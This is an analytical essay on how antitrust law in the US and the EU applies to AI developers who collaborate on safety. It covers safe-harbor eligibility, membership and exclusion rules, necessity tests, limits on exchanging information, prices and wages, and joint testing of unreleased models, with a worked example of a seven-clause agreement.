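Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Just Security explains that the original developer's monitors cannot constrain such a model, and that other people can cheaply train away its refusals. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, so it would benefit more from joint tests before release than from warnings afterward. A safe harbor that excluded open-weight developers would leave out the companies whose mistakes are hardest to reverse.

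Outside evaluators usually do not compete with the developers they test, so a contract between one evaluator and one developer raises few antitrust concerns. The risk grows when several rivals use the same evaluator, as in Alaga and Schuett's mutual-auditor scheme, but the evaluator can reduce it by keeping each developer's secrets from the others. For pools of AI training data, ICLE would require an independent administrator, aggregated or anonymous data, no current prices or business plans, and equal access for other companies. An independent administrator would suit safety testing well, but aggregated or anonymous data would not always work, because developers may need to know exactly which model failed. The 2015 exemption and the 2026 bill both cover companies and nonprofits in general, including evaluators.

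The 2026 bill excludes foreign governments and the bodies they control, but private foreign developers, such as the French company Mistral, would seem to qualify. Private Chinese developers might also qualify, which the sponsors may not have intended. An American developer could have good reasons to warn a Chinese company about a biological weapons risk, but export controls might still forbid sharing the details.

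An American safe harbor also would not protect developers from competition law abroad. Hua and Belfield explain that EU competition law can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. A pause among American developers could therefore be illegal in the EU even if US law exempted it.

### How membership rules can shut out rivals

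Being eligible for a safe harbor does not give a startup the right to join any particular group. Suppose developers A, B and C share tests and warnings but refuse to admit D. Customers may then trust the members' models more than D's, and D may be unable to match the members' safeguards.

The Associated Press was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Its bylaws barred members from supplying news to outsiders and made it very hard for a member's competitor to join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act, even though excluded newspapers could get news from other agencies. The cooperative could still select its members, but it could no longer count an applicant's competition with a member against the applicant. By the same reasoning, a safety collaboration could reject a developer because it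 stores secrets carelessly, but not because it is taking a member's customers.

The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled a member without giving it a way to challenge the decision. The Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. The lack of a hearing did not change the analysis. An appeals process for rejected applicants may be fair and sensible, but it would not protect A, B and C from a per se claim if their group controlled something D needed to compete effectively.

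Exclusion from a safety group's tests would do D little harm at first, because D could probably buy similar tests elsewhere. If banks and hospitals later refused to buy any model that had not passed the group's tests, D could not sell to them without access. D's antitrust claim would grow stronger as more customers relied on the tests.

Singh sees this danger in Project Glasswing, the consortium of more than 40 companies that received early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Google could use the model to fix flaws in its browser before smaller rivals could use it on theirs. CrowdStrike was a member but smaller security companies were not, and Singh says it was unclear how the project chose its members. She thinks a court could treat the exclusion as a joint refusal to deal. The claim would be weak if Anthropic alone chose its partners, because a company acting alone can usually choose its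 customers, but much stronger if existing members could veto their competitors.

Singh also worries that the group's security practices will become an unofficial standard that outsiders cannot meet. Formal standards carry the same risk, even when anyone can join the body that writes them. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association's open membership allowed makers of steel conduit to recruit 230 people to join and vote against approving plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. According to the appeals court opinion, the jury awarded the plastic conduit's maker $3.8 million, which was trebled to $11.4 million. Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, argued that it was in effect lobbying, since many governments adopted the private association's code as law, but the Supreme Court rejected the defense.

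AI developers could exclude a whole class of competitors with a single requirement in a safety standard. Suppose A, B and C get a standards body to require that a developer be able to withdraw any model after release. The rule has a serious safety rationale, but no open-weight model could meet it, so it would also remove some of the cheapest competing models. The Supreme Court wrote in *Allied Tube* that a private body can promote competition if it sets standards "based on the merits of objective expert judgments" and its procedures prevent members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. A, B and C would face less antitrust risk if independent experts wrote the rule and considered whether a different safeguard could make open-weight models safe enough.

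Some proposals would make fair access a condition of protection. Abbott would withhold his safe harbors from groups whose access rules exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. The U.S. Senate bill has no such condition. Its sharing clause does not permit boycotts, but an excluded developer would have to sue and persuade a court that its exclusion was a boycott. Congress could instead require any group that uses the exemption to publish its admission criteria and accept every applicant that meets them.

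Wider membership makes leaks more likely, and a criminal could set up a fake startup to collect jailbreaks. A group could deal with these risks by checking applicants' security and sending the details of an unfixed flaw only to companies whose models have it. Singh points to another possible channel, a planned center under the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information about AI security threats. Companies outside a private group could get warnings there without asking competitors for membership.

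## Necessity tests and the exclusion of prices, customers, wages and strategy

Developers can have a protected purpose and fair membership rules and still agree to more than safety requires. Lawmakers can limit this with a necessity test, which removes protection from terms the project does not need. They can also exclude from protection the subjects that rivals would most like to coordinate on, such as prices, customers, wages and business plans.

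### Four versions of the test

Suppose developer A tests developer B's unreleased model, and their contract gives A's testers B's complete training records. A short summary of those records would let the testers find nearly all the same flaws. The table shows whether the companies would lose their antitrust protection because that alternative was available.

| Test | Where it appears | Would a less restrictive means defeat protection? |
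|---|---|---|
| Reasonably necessary | The 2000 guidelines and court decisions on ancillary restraints | Yes, if it is practical, significantly less restrictive and about as effective |
| Reasonably required | National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably, but the Act does not say |
| Indispensable | The European Union's main competition rule | Yes, if it is practical and about as effective |
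| Purpose only | The 2015 cybersecurity exemption and the 2026 bill | No, but it may be evidence of another motive |

The withdrawn guidelines, in a passage Felstead quotes, protected a term from the per se rule if it was "reasonably necessary" to achieve a joint project's benefits to competition. The term did not have to be essential. Sharing the full records would lose protection if the companies could share the summary instead, unless the summary caused the testers to miss, say, a third of the flaws. The agencies normally considered only alternatives that were practical when the companies signed, so a better method invented later would not count against the contract. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), saying that antitrust law does not require businesses to use "anything like the least restrictive means".

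"Reasonably required" probably leads to the same result, since A hardly requires the full records if a summary works nearly as well. But the companies would have less guidance on how close to equally effective an alternative must be.

The European Commission interprets "indispensable" to mean reasonably necessary, which is much less strict than the word sounds. It applies this test to the agreement as a whole as well as to each term, so developers A and B would also have to explain why each could not simply test its own model.

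Under a purpose test, A and B keep their protection if they honestly wanted the records for safety. The alternative still matters as evidence of their purpose. If A's testers knew that a summary would be enough, a jury might suspect that A wanted the records to learn how B trains its models.

A necessity test also has to specify what an agreement's term must be necessary for. The guidelines measured necessity against benefits to competition, so copying their wording into an AI safe harbor would do little to protect a release delay whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe. Congress would have to write something like "reasonably necessary to reduce" a named danger. The expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel who opposed weighing lost competition against safety also said that the agencies lack the authority and expertise to do it. A statute could give them the authority but not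 the expertise, and a judge deciding whether a 90-day delay could have been 30 days would still have to understand the model.

The uncertainty of a necessity test is worth accepting for terms that restrict products or workers. It is harder to justify for urgent warnings, because a researcher should not have to consider whether a shorter warning would be enough.

### When an exchange of information is itself illegal

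Competitors can violate Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on what to do with it. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), makers of gypsum board had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. They said they did this to comply with a law against price discrimination. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the calls for that reason, so a legitimate purpose does not by itself make an exchange lawful. But the Court also said that exchanges can make markets more competitive, and that courts should mainly consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information.

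Sotomayor (2001), then an appeals judge, applied those factors to pay in *Todd v. Exxon Corp*. An Exxon employee had accused 14 oil companies, which earned 80–90% of the industry's revenue, of sharing detailed salary data. A consulting firm compiled the data, but the companies could get figures drawn from as few as three competitors. Their staff also met at least three times a year and discussed future salary budgets. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

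Under *Todd*, an information exchange is more suspicious if the data are current or about the future, identify particular companies, and are kept secret from the people on the other side of the market. It is also more dangerous when products are easy to compare. Jobs at different oil companies were not identical, but Sotomayor concluded that the companies had in effect made them comparable by matching them to a set of jobs at Chevron and adjusting for the differences.

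Common safety tests could have a similar effect for AI models. If four developers run the same tests and exchange every score, each can track its rivals' progress more closely. This is a reason to limit who sees the scores while still using common tests, which also help customers compare products if the developers publish the results.

The government still brings such cases. In 2023, the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sent them detailed reports. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Agri Stats argued that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. The judge refused to end the case on that basis, and the parties announced a proposed settlement in May 2026, shortly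 before trial.

The Justice Department said it is a red flag when companies consider information "too sensitive to share with the broader market" but share it with their closest competitors. This rule works well for chicken prices but badly for jailbreaks, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help criminals. Developers can reduce suspicion by also warning the government and affected companies outside the group, and by publishing the jailbreak once they have fixed it.

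### Prices and costs

An agreement on any part of a price is illegal per se under Section 1. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers interest-free credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price fixing, although each wholesaler could still choose the price of its beer.

Felstead gives two examples of how AI developers might engage in price fixing. They might set a minimum price for their safest models, or agree not to undercut each other so that they can afford safety research. In a 2022 decision Felstead cites, a federal appeals court said that even considering the benefits a price-fixing defendant claimed would have been a legal error, unless an exception to the per se rule applied.

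Exchanging cost information is not illegal per se, but it can help a rival estimate how far a company could cut its prices. For example, if developers compare how much a safety filter adds to the cost of each answer, they may learn how efficiently their rivals' models run. They could instead compare the percentage by which the filter increases computing.

Section 5 can reach unaccepted offers to fix prices, and also one-sided practices that make prices easier to coordinate, such as announcing increases well in advance. But in the 1984 gasoline-additives decision, which ITIF quotes, an appeals court required some sign of oppressiveness when there is no tacit agreement, such as evidence of anticompetitive intent or the lack of an independent business reason. A developer that announces a price increase early so that customers can budget for it should be safe.

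### Customers and territories

Competitors also violate Section 1 per se if they divide customers, regions or types of product. In *United States v. Topco* (1972), small supermarket chains had given one another exclusive territories for a shared store brand. They said this helped them compete with much larger chains, but the Supreme Court still ruled it illegal.

Felstead gives the example of two developers agreeing that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers. This would break the same rule, even if the developers thought they were only avoiding duplicated safety work. They can instead divide the safety work itself, with developer A writing the biology tests and developer B writing the cybersecurity tests. The contract should leave A free to do its own cybersecurity research and sell to security companies.

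An offer to divide customers can violate Section 5 even if the rival ignores it. In 2015 the FTC brought such a case against Drug Testing Compliance Group, which had proposed to a competitor that neither company take the other's customers. A safety lead who emails a rival "you take the hospitals and we'll take the banks" would create the same problem, even if the aim was to let each company specialize in one set of risks.

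### Wages and hiring

Employers that compete for staff can violate Section 1 by fixing wages or agreeing not to hire one another's workers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees, and it sued Lucasfilm soon afterward. The seven companies later paid $435 million in total to settle a class action on behalf of about 64,000 workers.

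Some of the companies had worked together on real projects, but their promises not to solicit each other's staff covered employees who had nothing to do with those projects. The 2011 settlement with the first six companies still allowed such promises if a collaboration reasonably required them. Each promise had to be in writing, identify the employees, cover only those expected to work on the project, and end on a stated date or event. AI developers could use those terms as a model.

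The DOJ and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) replaced guidance from 2016. The agencies warn that a no-hire agreement can be a crime, and that a ban on cold-calling counts as such an agreement even if the companies can still hire people who apply. A restriction that is reasonably necessary to a broader collaboration may get a fuller analysis. Sharing pay data may be illegal even within a legitimate joint venture.

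The agencies issued these guidelines in the last days of the Biden administration, but the guidelines appear to remain in effect. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against them because of their timing, not their substance, according to Mondaq's *FTC Launches Labor Markets Task Force*. The guidelines do not bind courts. Criminal prosecutions in Texas, Colorado and Maine failed, as Vinson & Elkins' *FTC Labor Market Task Force* recounts, but in April 2025 a Nevada jury convicted a home-health executive of fixing nurses' wages.

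Civil enforcement has continued under Ferguson. In February 2026 the FTC finalized an order against Adamas, a building-services contractor that had restricted its customers from hiring its workers. The agency relied on both Section 1 and Section 5, according to Reed Smith's *FTC takes action against B2B no poach agreements*. An outside AI evaluator would run a similar risk if it made every developer it tested promise not to hire its staff.

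Under the 2025 guidelines, companies can compete for workers even if they sell different things. Evaluators and developers want many of the same researchers, so wage rules may also apply to a nonprofit testing group. If A and B lend staff to a joint test, each should keep paying its own people without telling the other how much.

ITIF opposes a separate section on workers in any new collaboration guidelines, arguing that harm to workers is not an antitrust injury unless consumers are also harmed. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Todd*, where the employee could sue over lower pay without showing that gasoline prices had risen. Researchers at AI companies would have the same kind of claim, which is another reason for a safe harbor to exclude wages explicitly.

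### Release plans and other strategy

An agreement on release dates may be an output restriction, but merely exchanging the dates falls under the rule of reason. Two early Supreme Court cases show which kinds of information exchange are risky. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers reported their individual sales and stocks and discussed future production, and the Court found a violation. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), flooring producers shared average costs and information about past sales, much of which they also made public, and the Court found no violation.

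In 2013, the FTC accused Bosley, a hair-restoration company, of violating Section 5 by spending years exchanging information with a rival about future products, expansion plans and discounts. The agency did not allege that the companies had agreed on prices. Bosley settled.

AI developers would risk a similar case if their safety staff exchanged product plans for the coming year. If one developer learns that no competitor will release a better model before October, it has less reason to hurry or cut its prices. It might instead use a rival's launch date to release its own model first, which would help customers, so such an exchange is not always harmful. But few safety tasks require a year of product plans.

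### Testing an unreleased model

Joint testing is difficult because the information that makes it useful is also commercially sensitive. A test for hacking ability also shows how well the model writes code, and the model's speed gives clues to its size and running costs.

The timing of a test can also reveal a launch date. If C has usually released a model about five weeks after sending it for testing, and it sends a new one on March 2, B can guess that the launch will be around April 6, even if the contract forbids C to mention the date.

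A necessity test cannot remove this problem, because the testers need the model, but it can limit who has access and what they report. An outside evaluator could send C the full results and warn the others only if the model crosses an agreed danger level. The developers could also submit models for testing at regular intervals, whether or not a launch was near, so the date of a test revealed less. This would cost more and might mean testing an unfinished version, so C would still need a final check before release.

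### What the usual safeguards leave exposed

Companies normally combine several precautions, each of which has a gap.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Keeps test results from staff who set prices or plan products | Executives who oversee both teams, and testers who later change jobs |
| Independent intermediary | Keeps rivals from seeing one another's models | Anything sensitive in its reports |
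| Delay | Makes the data less useful for current decisions | Urgent flaws, which companies need to know about immediately |
| Aggregation | Hides one company's figures in a total or average | Companies in a small group, whose figures others can work out |
| Logs | Show who saw what, and when | Unrecorded conversations |
| Antitrust counsel | Stops a meeting from straying into forbidden subjects | Conversations outside the meeting |

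*Todd* shows that using an intermediary does not by itself stop competitors from sharing sensitive information. A consultant handled the oil companies' salary surveys, but it gave them detailed figures, and they still discussed salaries face to face. An AI evaluator would protect its clients better by deciding in advance which results each one can see and refusing requests for more.

Separate teams also need separate software permissions. If a developer's AI agent can read both a rival's test results and the developer's own product plans, it could carry information between them without any employee intending it. A Justice Department official told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The advice applies equally to a tool that reads safety data.

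The proposed Agri Stats settlement shows how the government uses delay and aggregation. Data in the remaining reports would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and data reflecting production decisions at least 90 days old. According to WilmerHale, Agri Stats could not rank individual processors and would have to report many figures no more precisely than by quartile. Those limits could work for annual statistics on AI accidents, but not for urgent warnings. If only four developers took part, reporting by quartile would aggregate nothing, because each quartile would contain one company.

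In a small group, a company can use the average to work out a competitor's figure. Suppose four developers report how often their models answer a dangerous request, and the average is 6%. Developer D's own rate is 3%, so it knows that the other three rates add up to 21%. If two of those companies have published rates of 5% and 6%, the third company's rate must be 10%. The agencies' old safe harbor for information exchanges required at least five contributors, so these four could not have used it.

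Logs and lawyers mainly help the companies prove that they followed their rules. Logs can also hurt the companies, because plaintiffs can usually demand them and will look for improper entries. Keeping logs is still better than having no record, especially if a safe harbor requires the companies to prove their purpose.

Developers could show their safeguards to the government before they start collaborating. In September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A detailed plan for controlling test results would be more informative than a general request for an exemption.

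### One agreement with seven clauses

Suppose A, B, C and D, which together have 88% of the illustrative market, sign the following agreement. E and F are not members.

| Clause | Under Section 1 today | Under the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share any jailbreak that produces weapons instructions within 24 hours | Very probably lawful | Protected |
| 2. Test one another's unreleased models for weapons risks | Probably lawful with safeguards | Protected |
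| 3. If one model fails, hold back all comparable models for 90 days | May be illegal per se | Protected if they notify the Justice Department first |
| 4. Exchange planned launch dates for the next year | Risky under the rule of reason | Probably not protected |
| 5. Do not hire one another's evaluators | Illegal per se unless reasonably necessary to the tests | Uncertain |
| 6. Add a 3% safety surcharge to every bill | Illegal per se | Almost certainly not protected |
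| 7. Refuse to do business with non-members | May be illegal per se | Doubtful |

When one developer reports a jailbreak, the others need the actual prompt to check their own models, so the clause on sharing jailbreak data should pass any of the four tests. They don't need the name of the customer who used the prompt. Lawyers cannot study every warning within 24 hours, but they can approve in advance a standard form that has no space for customer or product details.

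In joint tests, an independent evaluator could replace testers from rival companies. If it finds as many flaws as they would, direct access by competitors is not reasonably necessary. If the evaluator lacks the skills for a particular test, the developers could lend it a few specialists who do no product work.

A necessity test would make the biggest difference to the release hold. If A's model fails and B's has already passed the same test, the developers would struggle to show why B must wait 90 days. A standard that holds back each model only until it passes would be less restrictive. A shared hold would be easier to justify if A's failure revealed a flaw that the test had missed in all four models, but only until the developers had retested them. The bill has no necessity test, so it would protect the full 90 days if the companies' purpose was sound.

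Scheduling tests doesn't justify sharing launch dates among the developers. The evaluator needs only the delivery date of the next model, and the other developers don't need even that. They don't need the dates to enforce the hold either, because a public release is easy to see. Sharing the dates also makes the hold more suspicious, since each company would know which of its rivals' launches a delay would affect.

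The developers reasonably worry that an evaluator who has studied all four models will take their secrets to a new employer. Confidentiality agreements would reduce much of that risk. If those were not enough, the companies could agree not to solicit a dozen named evaluators until the tests ended. A ban on hiring anyone who does safety evaluations would be much broader than the project needs, and it would lower the bargaining power of people with scarce skills. The bill does not mention hiring, so the developers would have to argue that the ban was part of their exclusive security purpose.

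If the four companies have combined sales of $20 billion and the tests cost $40 million, a 3% surcharge raises $600 million, 15 times the cost of the tests. But a surcharge that raised exactly $40 million would also be price fixing, as the beer wholesalers' agreement on credit was. Each developer could instead pay $10 million toward the tests and decide for itself whether to raise its prices.

**Refusal to deal.** E's careless security might justify excluding it from the warning system, but not refusing to sell it computing power or data. The members could limit this clause to unfixed jailbreaks and leave each company free to choose its own customers and suppliers.

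The developers should leave out of the contract the surcharge, the exchange of launch dates and the general refusal to deal, even if they expect a court to judge each clause separately. A plaintiff could use those clauses to argue that the whole agreement had a commercial purpose, and the release hold might then lose its protection under the bill too.
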